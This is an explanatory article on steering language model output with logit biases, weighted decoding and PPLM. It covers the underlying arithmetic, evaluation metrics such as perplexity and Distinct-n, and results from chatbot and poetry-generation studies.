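# Steering language models by raising the probability of chosen words

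## How adding a number to a word's score changes what a model writes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software running the model draws the next token from them. Adding a positive number to a token's logit before the draw makes that token more likely, and adding a negative number makes it less likely. The added number is called a logit bias. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) note in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that major hosted models and inference programs offer it as a documented setting. Users can therefore steer the text without access to the model's weights or a training run.

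People use a logit bias to give text some property, such as a topic, a polite tone or the absence of insults, which researchers call the attribute. The bias changes the scores of words chosen because they tend to go with the attribute, so the word list is only a proxy for it. The main alternative, discriminator-guided decoding, uses a second model to estimate how likely each possible continuation is to have the attribute, and adjusts the probabilities to match. A word list needs less computation but is cruder, and the arithmetic of the bias explains much of how it fails.

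### From scores to probabilities

The formula that turns logits into probabilities is the softmax. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit ℓ and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

p(x) = e^ℓ(x) / Σ e^ℓ(y)

Suppose a model with a four-word vocabulary has to continue "The view was", and a user who wants warmer descriptions adds 2 to the logit of "superb".

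| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit with bias | Probability with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 3 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.41 |
| fine | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.15 |
| superb | 1 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.41 |
| odd | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 |

The higher score raises the probability of "superb" from about 9% to 40%. The probabilities of the other words all fall by the same proportion, so "nice" is still 2.7 times as likely as "fine".

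A token's odds are the probability that it comes next divided by the probability that it does not. Adding δ to the token's logit multiplies its odds by exactly e^δ, because its term in the softmax sum grows by that factor while the other terms stay the same. For "superb", a δ of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.39, from 0.095 to 0.705, which is a probability of 0.41. A δ of 5 multiplies the odds by 148, and a δ of −100 in practice bans the token. Adding the same δ to each of fifty words multiplies the odds that the next token is one of them by e^δ and keeps their probabilities in the same proportions to one another. Adding the same number to every token in the vocabulary leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

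### Drawing the token

The result also depends on how the software chooses each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while pure sampling draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested both on GPT-2 Large in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. With greedy decoding, 74% of passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.28% of human-written passages. Pure sampling rarely produced loops, but the text became incoherent. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together are drawn often.

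Much software therefore cuts off the tail of unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling, proposed by Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This set is small when a few tokens have most of the probability and larger when many continuations are plausible. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave some theoretical support for this practice by showing that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. The software may also divide all logits by a temperature t, and a t below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely.

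The effect of a bias depends on these settings. With k = 2 in the four-word example, "superb" never appears, because "nice" and "fine" take both places. A bias of 0.5 on "superb" doesn't change this. A bias of 2, added before the cut, replaces "fine" with "superb" and gives "superb" an even chance. If the software adds the bias after the cut, no bias of any size can restore the word. At temperature t = 0.5, a bias of 2 added before the division has the same effect as a bias of 4 added after it. A bias can also raise a nonsensical token above the threshold that would otherwise have excluded it. The bias δ therefore doesn't determine the control strength on its own, where control strength is how far steering may move the model from its own probabilities.

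### Why a constant bias is hard to set

The usable range of δ is narrow because its effect is exponential. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, any particular content word is improbable at most steps. If a word has a probability of 0.1% at every step, δ = 2 raises it to about 0.7%, less than one use in 100 tokens, so a short paragraph will probably not contain it. δ = 5 raises it to about 13%, or one use in eight tokens, which is too often for ordinary prose. At around δ = 3, the probability is 2% and the word appears occasionally.

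In real text, a word's probability changes from step to step. After "The knight drew his", a model might give "sword" a probability of 50%, while in another sentence it might give it 0.01%. A bias of 4 raises these to 98% and 0.5%. The same bias therefore nearly rules out the alternatives where the word already fits, but has little visible effect where it doesn't. Repetition can add to the effect. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave a repeated phrase a higher probability with each repetition, for the vast majority of phrases they tried. If a bias is strong enough to make the model write a word a few times, it then multiplies odds that repetition has already raised.

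*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) shows how sharp the transition is. As a baseline for their discriminator-guided method, Yang and Klein added a constant to the logits of the words on a topic list, using GPT-2 Medium and top-k sampling with k = 10. They tuned the constant on a list of fantasy words, with 60 texts per setting. A classifier estimated grammaticality on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and researchers usually read a low value as a sign of fluency.

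| Bias | Listed words used per text | Grammaticality | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 34.5 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 34.9 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 34.7 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.47 | 14.5 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 2.32 | 0.40 | 8.4 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 2.35 | 0.41 | 7.5 | 0.04 |

Biases of 1 and 2 had no visible effect. This may be partly because the model chose only from the ten most likely tokens, so a fantasy word that the bias raised to eleventh place still could not appear. At 8 and above, the model mostly repeated the word list. Only a bias of 4 was usable in this test, and it made the text repetitive on the seven topic lists of the main test, where the share of distinct word pairs fell to 0.42, compared with 0.78 for the unsteered model. Sixty texts per setting is a small sample, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. The odds rule holds for any model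 with a softmax, but the usable range of biases may differ in other models.

### What the bias ought to be

Probability theory gives the size of the ideal correction. Let a stand for the event that the finished text has the attribute, and x for a candidate token. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | prefix, a) = P(x | prefix) × P(a | prefix, x) / P(a | prefix)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The rule is then to multiply each token's probability by the probability that the text will have the attribute, given the prefix and that token. The ideal bias to add to each token's logit is therefore log P(a | prefix, x). Yang and Klein start from this factorisation. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction of the same form from reinforcement learning, and prove that one fixed set of biases is enough when the correction varies across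 tokens in the same way after every prefix.

The ideal correction can multiply a token's probability by at most 1 / P(a | prefix), because no probability exceeds 1. If half of all continuations of a review would be positive anyway, the correction can at most double any token's probability. For a topic that one continuation in a thousand would reach, the limit is a factor of 1,000. The correction disappears once the text is certain to have the attribute whatever comes next, because every token then gets the same factor and the model's own probabilities are unchanged. A constant bias, by contrast, still raises the probability of "dragon" after the word has appeared ten times.

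A word list replaces the context-dependent factor with one constant per word. A user who adds 2 to the score of "good" is in effect assuming that, after any prefix, a text that continues with "good" is 7.4 times as likely to end up positive as one that continues with an unlisted word.

Adding a fixed number to a word's score can steer the text the wrong way after a negation. Take the prefix "The film was not", with invented numbers, and suppose the model assigns "good" and "bad" equal probability as the next word. A discriminator for positive sentiment gives the text a probability of 0.1 of being positive if it continues with "good" and 0.8 if it continues with "bad". Multiplying by these probabilities favours "bad" by 8 to 1. A word list that adds 2 to the score of "good" favours "good" by 7.4 to 1, so the two methods differ by a factor of 59. If the list also subtracts 2 from the score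 of "bad", the preference for "good" rises to 55 to 1.

After "The film was", the same list steers the text in the right direction. A list can therefore work on average but fail in nearly every negated sentence. Sarcasm, quotation and second meanings ("a good deal of blood") cause the same problem. The discriminator in the example is assumed to be correct, but a real one has to evaluate unfinished text and makes errors too.

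A list also gives no boost to relevant words that are not on it. Yang and Klein did not count listed words in their main test, because a model can score well simply by repeating the list. They instead counted related words, taking for each listed word its nearest neighbour in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. GPT-2 Medium's texts contained an average of 0.14 of these unlisted words with the constant bias and 0.22 without any steering, so boosting the listed topic words had made the other topic words rarer. Repeating a listed word such as "planet" can still make a text on topic in some sense, and human readers marked 49% of the biased texts as on topic, against 16% of the unsteered ones, though they judged the two sets in separate comparisons.

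### Measuring whether the steering worked

That disagreement is typical. Any test of steering has to establish whether the text has the attribute and whether it is still worth reading, and none of the usual measures is enough on its own to establish either.

Attribute accuracy is the share of generated texts that a classifier, a judge model or a person finds to have the attribute. A classifier has to return some label even for gibberish. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) steered models through an internal code instead of the logits, adjusting the code until classifiers inside the system predicted the target labels. A judge model rated 20 of the resulting texts and classified nine as word salad, eleven as broken or off-subject prose, and none as a fluent review. The benchmark's official classifiers still gave scores of 41% to 47% across four attributes, where guessing would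 score 42.5%. Such scores can mislead when a test set has only one target combination, because the classifiers may give broken text a default label that happens to match the target. Bing and Shao reported the failing method on a broader test set to avoid this.

Measured accuracy also depends on the judge and its instructions. A discriminator that steered the text will naturally score it highly, so *Mix and Match* (2022) reports accuracy under outside classifiers as well as the one that did the steering. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its prompt told it to classify repetitive or broken text by whatever attribute the words still conveyed. Under that prompt, "wonderful" repeated forty times counts as positive. This is a defensible way to isolate the attribute, but the resulting accuracy figure doesn't measure readability. The study had the judge rate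 fluency separately.

Perplexity is the usual automatic stand-in for fluency. A language model, often GPT-2 Large, scores a text of m tokens t₁ … tₘ:

PPL = exp( −(1/m) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Repetitive text has low perplexity because it is very easy to predict. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.50 for the looping greedy text and 12.38 for human text, and they argued that good generated text should be close to the human value, not below it. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles, which had an average perplexity of 412. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times lowered the average to 4.84. Short passages had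 much higher perplexity than long ones. In a related test, deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

The fault lies in the definition, as Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show. Write G for the distribution of texts that a generator produces and R for the scoring model. The logarithm of the perplexity is, up to division by the text length, the cross-entropy of the two, which splits into two terms:

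H(G, R) = H(G) + KL(G ‖ R)

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's output, a measure of its variety, and KL(G ‖ R) measures how far the output departs from the scoring model's predictions. The score can fall because the text became more plausible or because the generator became more monotonous, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. A program that always emits the scoring model's single most probable text gets the lowest possible score. Franca and Tong also built a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus. It scored 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for a trained model. The cycle was also more varied than the real text as measured by word entropy, a common safeguard against repetition.

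Different scoring models can also give the same texts very different perplexities. Under GPT, OpenAI's 2018 model, Yang and Klein's biased texts had a perplexity of 33.8, slightly better than the 37.1 of the unsteered texts, although people rated their fluency at 2.50 out of 5 and that of the unsteered texts at 4.11. Under Transformer-XL, another model of the period, the biased texts averaged 7,802, with a spread so wide that a few extreme texts probably account for most of that average. Good writing can also score badly if its style is unfamiliar to the model. Closing lines from Shakespeare's sonnets scored 333.8 under GPT, several times worse than any of the machine-written endings. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used a newer scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that perplexity still did not correspond to coherence, which it attributes to highly repetitive text.

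Distinct-n measures variety directly. It is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) computes it over all samples pooled, which would immediately reveal the 400-token cycle, since that program writes the same text every time. Distinct-n does not detect disorder, however. On GPT-2, Bing and Shao got their highest share of distinct word pairs, 0.50, from the broken texts, whose perplexity was 132, while readable texts had about 0.30. *RangeSWA* (2026) therefore calls for reading perplexity, word entropy and repeated four-word sequences together.

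Length distorts Distinct-n as well. Each further word adds to the total, but only a new word adds to the count of different ones, so longer texts score lower. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, confirmed a steep decline even when every text came from the same fixed word distribution. They proposed dividing the number of different tokens by the number that C random draws from a vocabulary of V equally likely tokens would produce on average:

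V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C]

Across ten dialogue systems, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead ranks each text's diversity only against texts of the same length. Length matters for steering because a bias can change how long a text runs. Diversity scores also depend on how many texts are pooled, so Yang and Klein's figures, which come from 60 texts per topic, are not comparable with those of a study that pooled thousands.

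Human fluency ratings, usually from 1 to 5, are the measure closest to what a user cares about, but raters seldom know exactly what they are rating. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reviewed how machine translation researchers had measured fluency and found that annotators almost never received a proper definition. Raters also use the scale differently. In *CoPiT* (2026), a small evaluation of Mongolian translations, some annotators kept to the lower part of the scale and others to the upper part. Yang and Klein had their own system's output rated in four comparisons, and its average ranged from 4.16 to 4.30 depending on what it was compared with. A difference of a tenth of a point therefore means little, but the drop from 4.11 to 2.50 for the biased texts is far too large to explain this way. A person who reads one text at a time also cannot notice that a system writes much the same thing every time.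 Holtzman and colleagues therefore combined human judgements with the model's own probabilities. On their combined score, where higher is better, top-k sampling with k = 40 got 0.19 and top-p sampling with p = 0.95 got 0.97.

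## Word weights in early poetry and chat systems

By 2017 researchers were already adding weights to word scores in programs that wrote poems and chat replies. Most of these programs chose words by beam search instead of drawing them at random. In beam search, the software keeps a fixed number of partial texts (the beam size), extends each by every possible next word, scores the results and carries only the best ones to the next step. Weighted decoding adds the user's preferences to that score. For a partial text y, a candidate word w and an input x, such as the message that the program has to answer, the score is

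score(y, w) = score(y) + log P(w | y, x) + Σ λᵢ × fᵢ(w, y, x)

Each f is a feature, a number that the software computes for the candidate word, and each λ is the weight that the user or developer gives it. A feature that equals 1 for words on a list and 0 for all others works like a logit bias. Other features have a range of values, as word length does, or depend on the text so far.

Beam search doesn't rescale the scores into probabilities after adding the weights, so a word's bonus counts toward the text's total score each time the word appears.

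### A poetry generator with sliders

*Hafez* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2017) used weighted decoding to let people revise computer-written poems. Given a topic, the system finds related words that rhyme and works out which word sequences fit the metre and end in those rhymes. It then searches these sequences with a recurrent neural network, a language model that processes text word by word and updates a running summary. Because the search is limited to these sequences, the weights can't break the poem's form, however high the user sets them.

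Users could name words to encourage, with a fixed weight of 5, or to ban, with a fixed weight of −5. Sliders set the weights of seven more features: curse words, repeated words, alliteration, word length squared, topic words, sentiment and concreteness. The alliteration feature equaled 1 if a word started with the same consonant sound as the word before it. The sentiment and concreteness features used each word's score from a published list. In a poem about love, raising the weights for sentiment and alliteration changed "A lonely part of you and me tonight" to "A lovely dream of you and me tonight".

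In 62 completed tasks, paid online workers rated a default poem, then moved the sliders to make at least five more. In 71% of the tasks they rated at least one adjusted poem above the default, and the best poem gained 1.4 stars out of 5 on average. Choosing the best of six or more poems would likely have produced some gain even if the sliders did nothing useful, and the study had no comparison group with randomly moved sliders. Eighteen other people compared the default poems with the reported best ones and agreed with the original ranking in 72% of cases.

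Ghazvininejad and colleagues also used the ratings to choose new default weights. For each slider, they fitted a curve to the change in rating and set the default at the curve's peak. The new defaults favored more topic words, more positive words, less repetition and less concreteness. In a test with 29 people, poems written with these defaults won 59% of comparisons. If each person made one comparison, that is 17 out of 29, which could easily happen by chance. Raters also preferred both positive and negative poems to neutral ones, and the team lead repeated this finding in USC Viterbi's *A Rose is a Rose is an Algorithm*. No single default weight can satisfy that preference, because a weight on sentiment pushes every poem in the same direction.

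Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues later objected in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) that Hafez could steer towards a topic only by including keywords. This limitation matters less in a four-line poem than in longer prose, because readers expect a poem about mountains to mention mountains.

### Making chat replies less generic

Chat models of the period often answered "I don't know" to almost anything, because a bland reply is fairly probable after most messages. Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, raised the scores of words related to the incoming message. In effect, the software builds a new weighted word list for each message. Their search maximises

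log P(Y | X) + α × topic similarity(X, Y) + β × embedding similarity(X, Y)

where X is the message and Y the reply. For the topic similarity, a statistical model trained on conversations estimates how strongly each word belongs to each of 50 topics and how likely it is to be a content word at all. The software averages these topic profiles over the words of each text, giving function words such as "the" little weight, and multiplies the two averages together as a dot product. The embedding similarity does the same with word vectors. Both measures are cheap to update as the reply grows, but they ignore word order.

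The model was a four-layer recurrent network trained on 23 million exchanges from film subtitles. Baheti and colleagues set α and β by hand after reading replies to 12 test messages. They then asked paid raters whether replies to 1,000 film lines were plausible and whether they added new information. Some versions also used re-ranking, in which a second model chooses among finished replies by how well each predicts the original message.

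| Source of the reply | Beam size | Plausible | Adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film script | – | 57% | 64% |
| Re-ranking only | 200 | 46% | 43% |
| Topic words in the input, constant bonus for topic words | 10 | 46% | 38% |
| Similarity scores | 10 | 35% | 55% |
| Similarity scores and re-ranking | 10 | 38% | 55% |
| Similarity scores and re-ranking | 200 | 45% | 53% |

At a beam size of 10 and without re-ranking, the similarity scores produced far more informative replies than the constant bonus, but raters found fewer of them plausible. Plausibility recovered only when the second model, which evaluated whole replies, could choose among 200 of them. The published samples still included a reply that was on topic but made no sense. It answered a message about finding a missing woman's car at a bus terminal with: "it was parked in a car crash near the road".

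### Four attributes in one chatbot

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) compared weighted decoding with conditional training, in which the model learns to follow a control label. The researchers scored each training reply automatically, for example by how rare its words were, and grouped the scores into ten ranges, which served as the labels. The model received the label as an extra input at every step while it learned to predict the reply. At test time, the user picks the label. Controlling a different attribute requires more training, whereas weighted decoding works on an unchanged model.

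Their chatbot was a two-layer recurrent network, first trained on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and then on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which two people with invented personalities get to know each other. For weighted decoding, they defined these features:

| Attribute | Value of the feature for a candidate word | Weights in the human study |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1 if the word would complete a word pair from one of the chatbot's earlier turns, otherwise 0 | −0.5, −1.25, −3.5, −∞ |
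| Specificity | Rarity of the word, from 0 to 1 | −10, −4, 4, 6, 8 |
| Relatedness | Cosine similarity between the word's vector and a vector for the partner's last message | −10, 0, 5, 10, 13 |
| Question-asking | 1 if the word is "?" or one of nine question words, otherwise 0 | None |

Four further repetition features covered repeated content words, repeats within a turn and word pairs copied from the partner. Rarity starts from the inverse document frequency, IDF(w) = log(R / c), where R is the number of replies in the data and c the number that contain the word. See and colleagues rescaled it so that the most common word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1:

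NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − min IDF) / (max IDF − min IDF)

A weight of 4 therefore gives the rarest word an advantage of e⁴, or about 55, over the most common one. A weight of 10 gives it an advantage of about 22,000. The published replies to a person who says they are studying law show the effect:

| Specificity weight | Reply |
|---|---|
| −5 | Oh |
| 0 | That sounds like a lot of fun! |
| 3 | That sounds like a lot of fun. How long have you been studying? |
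| 7 | I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test |
| 10 | Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui bu […] |

At a weight of 10, the model picked the rarest entries in the vocabulary, including fragments of other languages. A high weight on relatedness caused a different problem. Asked about going out for coffee, the chatbot answered "I do, usually at starbucks" at a weight of 5, but at 11 it listed "espresso, latte, tea, etc." Replies became nonsensical at different weights for different messages, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

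For the human study, See and colleagues tested 28 versions of the chatbot, each with more than 100 paid workers. Each worker chatted for six turns and then rated the conversation on eight qualities, mostly from 1 to 4. The researchers adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient raters.

Penalising repetition helped most. Without any penalty, 47% of the chatbot's word pairs had already appeared in its earlier turns, compared with 5% in human conversations. A weight of −3.5 cut this to under 1% and raised the engagingness rating from 2.29 to 2.93, when human partners scored 3.04. All later versions therefore included a repetition penalty. For specificity and relatedness, the ratings rose little or not at all and then fell steeply:

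| Weight | Measured level of the attribute | Engaging | Fluent | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity −10 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| Specificity −4 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| No specificity weight | 0.18 | 2.82 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| Specificity 4 | 0.21 | 2.96 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| Specificity 6 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Specificity 8 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 2.54 | 2.87 |
| Relatedness −10 | −0.09 | 2.45 | 3.26 | 3.12 |
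| Relatedness 0 | 0.14 | 2.97 | 3.55 | 3.70 |
| Relatedness 5 | 0.44 | 2.83 | 3.35 | 3.41 |
| Relatedness 10 | 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.93 | 3.12 |
| Relatedness 13 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 2.40 | 2.63 |

Each rating has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the gain from 2.82 to 2.96 is small, while the drop at a weight of 8 is unmistakable. (The two versions without a weight differ because the relatedness tests used stricter repetition penalties.)

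The measured levels suggest why raising specificity helped and raising relatedness didn't. Human replies in PersonaChat have a specificity of 0.21, the same as the chatbot's replies at a weight of 4. Their relatedness is only 0.17, close to the unsteered chatbot's 0.14, and even the lowest positive weight tested pushed relatedness far above the human level. A weight of 1 might have worked better, but the study did not test it.

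Conditional training was safer, with sensible replies in all the published samples, but its specificity settings covered a narrower range, from 0.15 to 0.25. At about the human level of specificity, the two methods received nearly the same engagingness ratings, 2.91 for conditional training and 2.96 for weighted decoding. In direct comparisons with the repetition-controlled chatbot, however, workers found the conditionally trained version more interesting 56% of the time, compared with 76% for the weighted decoding version with a weight of 4. A weight of 6 reached 84%, despite its lower fluency.

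Conditional training also failed to control repetition and relatedness, which weighted decoding could control. The training conversations contained too little repetition for the model to learn what the repetition label meant. The model also learned only a weak link between the relatedness label and its replies, because that label describes how a reply relates to another message.

### Why questions are hard to weight

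Repetition suits a word-level feature because the software can check for it exactly as it considers each next word. Rarity is also a property of single words, although rare words are only a proxy for having something specific to say. Whether a sentence is a question depends on how its words fit together. For example, "Do you like tea?" contains none of the nine question words, and "I'm learning how to knit" contains "how" but isn't a question. See and colleagues found that a negative weight suppressed statements that contain question words, and that a positive weight could produce "Who? When? How?" or a single "What" followed by seven question marks.

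The scoring formula explains the row of question marks. With a bonus of 5, another question mark raises the total score whenever the model gives it a probability above 0.7%, while an ordinary word always lowers the total. The bonus also comes too late to shape the sentence, because the earlier words have largely settled whether it is a question.

For conditional training, See and colleagues counted any reply with a question mark as a question and trained the model on eleven target rates, from 0% to 100%. Depending on the target, the chatbot asked questions in 1.4% to 97.7% of its replies, and the researchers used only this method to control questions in the human study. Adding the repetition penalty lowered the rate at the highest setting to 79.7%, because it penalized word pairs that many different questions share, such as "do you" and "what is". Applying the penalty only when choosing among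 finished replies raised the rate to 99.5%.

Workers found the chatbot most engaging when 66% of its replies contained a question, though the rate in human conversations was 29%. They rated its listening highest at 49%. Because people's task was to get to know each other, the preferred rate may be lower in ordinary conversation.

### What later tests confirmed

In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) showed new judges pairs of the recorded conversations and asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation. The judges preferred the version with a specificity weight of 4 to the repetition-controlled one in 66% of comparisons, and to the question-asking one in 59%. In the original ratings, specificity and question-asking had been practically tied. When Li and colleagues had each chatbot talk to itself, the three versions ranked in the same order.

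The exact weights apply only to small recurrent networks, but the sudden collapse has reappeared. In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe fluency falling rapidly once a decoding method's control strength passes a critical value. In *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) found that stronger control still reduced grammatical quality in chat models. By then "weighted decoding" usually meant adding an attribute classifier's log-probability, multiplied by a weight, to the model's own score. The sum has the same form as in Hafez, but the feature now depends on the whole reply so far.

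Shin and colleagues varied the weights from word to word depending on how concentrated the model's and the classifier's probabilities were. At matched grammar scores, this raised attribute accuracy by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points on a chat model with 176 million parameters. On Llama 2 7B, a much larger model from 2023, the gain was 0.2 points on one dataset and 1.6 to 2.7 on another when they controlled a single attribute.

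Sentence-level attributes remained difficult to control even with a classifier. With fixed weights on the small model, three methods reached 75% to 80% accuracy for emotion but only 41% to 71% for the type of utterance, such as a question or a request. Part of the gap may come from measurement error, because the classifier that judged the replies was right 90% of the time on emotion and 81% on utterance type.

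## PPLM: steering with a word list or with a small classifier

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes a language model's internal state, and the model then computes new scores from that state. Weighted decoding, by contrast, adjusts scores that the model has already computed. PPLM leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model needs no retraining. The user supplies either a bag of words (an unordered word list that represents the attribute) or a discriminator (here, a very small classifier), and the same procedure works with both.

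### From the internal state to the next word

The experiments used GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network in which every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token of the text so far. To compute the next token, the model compares the current position with each key, and the closer the match, the more the corresponding value contributes. Earlier text affects later text only through these keys and values, and PPLM changes them.

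For each new token, the software goes through these steps:

1. GPT-2 computes a probability for every possible next token from the latest token and the stored keys and values. This is a forward pass.
2. The word list or classifier turns the result into a score, log p(a | x), which is meant to be the log-probability that the text x has the attribute a.
3. The software computes the gradient of this score in a backward pass. The gradient gives, for every stored number, how fast the score would rise if that number increased slightly.
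4. The software adds a small multiple of the gradient to the keys and values. It repeats steps 1 to 4 three times for a word list and ten times for the sentiment classifier.
5. GPT-2 runs forward again with the changed keys and values and produces new probabilities.
6. The software mixes these with the original probabilities and draws the next token from the ten most likely.

With H for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the change to them, each update in step 4 is

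ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

The step size α is the main setting for how strongly PPLM steers the model, and setting it to 0 turns steering off. The exponent γ sets how much the software evens out strong and weak gradients.

PPLM therefore makes listed words more likely by changing GPT-2's record of the earlier text, roughly as if that text had been more about the topic, rather than by giving each word a fixed bonus. The effect varies from step to step, and related words that are not on the list can also become more likely. In one sample steered with a science list, "question" and "philosophers" came before "laws", the first word from the list to appear, but a single sample can't show how often this happens.

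PPLM takes far more computation than a logit bias. With three updates, GPT-2 needs four forward passes and three backward passes for every token, compared with one forward pass in ordinary generation. Unlike a logit bias, PPLM also requires access to the model's internals.

### The two kinds of score

For a word list w₁ … wₖ, the score is the log of the summed probabilities of the listed words:

log p(a | x) = log Σ p(wᵢ)

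This score is the log-probability that the next token is a listed word. The ideal correction requires the probability that the finished text will be about the topic, and the score measures something much narrower. In principle, the score is highest when every token is a listed word, although the user only wants some listed words to appear in the text.

Dathathri and colleagues made two adjustments for this reason. They changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent text. They also divided each gradient by the largest gradient size so far, instead of by its own size, so that the updates would be smaller where a listed word was unlikely to fit.

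The classifier is a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. It predicts a label from the average of GPT-2's output vectors over the text. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained it on SST-5, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The classifier has to score a next token that the software hasn't drawn yet, and a random draw has no gradient, so the software feeds GPT-2 a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

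### Keeping the text fluent

If the software followed only the attribute score, it would soon produce gibberish that scores well. PPLM guards against this in two ways. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the steered and the original next-token probabilities, a measure of their difference that is zero when they are identical. The software multiplies the penalty by 0.01 and includes it in the gradient, so each update also pulls the model back towards its original predictions.

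The second device, geometric-mean fusion, works on the probabilities themselves. With p for the original probability of a token and p̃ for the steered one, the software draws the token from

p̃^γgm × p^(1 − γgm) / β

where β rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In terms of logits, this is a weighted average of the steered and original values. Dathathri and colleagues set γgm to 0.9 for most topics, which keeps nine tenths of the change in each logit.

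The PPLM paper also uses reranking, in which the software writes ten texts, discards those with too many repeated word sequences and keeps those with the best attribute score. Reranking also works without steering, so it served as a comparison.

### The test on seven topics

Dathathri and colleagues wrote word lists for seven topics and combined each with 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on". With three texts per combination, each version of the system produced 420 texts. Nine annotators compared texts in pairs and marked which was on topic, or chose "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators rated fluency separately, from 1 to 5.

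The PPLM paper compared PPLM with two outside methods, CTRL and weighted decoding. CTRL is a conditionally trained model with 1.6 billion parameters and about 50 control codes, such as "Legal" or "Politics", which go at the start of a text. Weighted decoding used the same word lists as PPLM.

| Method | On topic | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
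| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 39.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 3.60 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 38.4 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 3.68 |
| Gradient steering only | 46.9% | 43.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 3.39 |
| Steering and reranking | 51.7% | 44.0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 3.52 |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 24.5 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 3.63 |
| Steering and reranking, rated against CTRL | 56.0% | – | – | – | – | 3.61 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 32.1 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 3.48 |
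| Steering and reranking, rated against weighted decoding | 47.8% | – | – | – | – | 3.87 |

Gradient steering raised the share of texts on topic by 36 percentage points and lowered fluency by 0.2 points. Reranking alone raised the share by only 5 points. If GPT-2 seldom writes about a topic, ten unsteered texts may contain nothing suitable. Reranking was also not very selective, because it kept the best three of every ten texts.

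The full system's ratings vary with what it was compared with, so it is fair to compare ratings only within each pair. In the comparison with CTRL, the full system was on topic in 56% of cases and CTRL in 50%, but only 100 texts came from CTRL, so the gap could easily be chance. CTRL's low perplexity is also hard to interpret, because its software chose the most likely token, or close to it, at every step.

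The full system scored 12 points higher than weighted decoding on topic and 0.39 higher on fluency. Dathathri and colleagues described the fluency scores as similar, which is true only if the 3.48 for weighted decoding is measured against the 3.52 from a different comparison.

Weighted decoding used a weak setting, however. It multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11, which equals a logit bias of about 2.4, and then sampled from the five most likely tokens. In Yang and Klein's later test on the same model, a bias of 2 had no visible effect, and only 4 was usable. Weighted decoding also had no reranking step, so the closest comparison is with gradient steering alone. Gradient steering still did better, at 46.9%, though in a separate set of comparisons.

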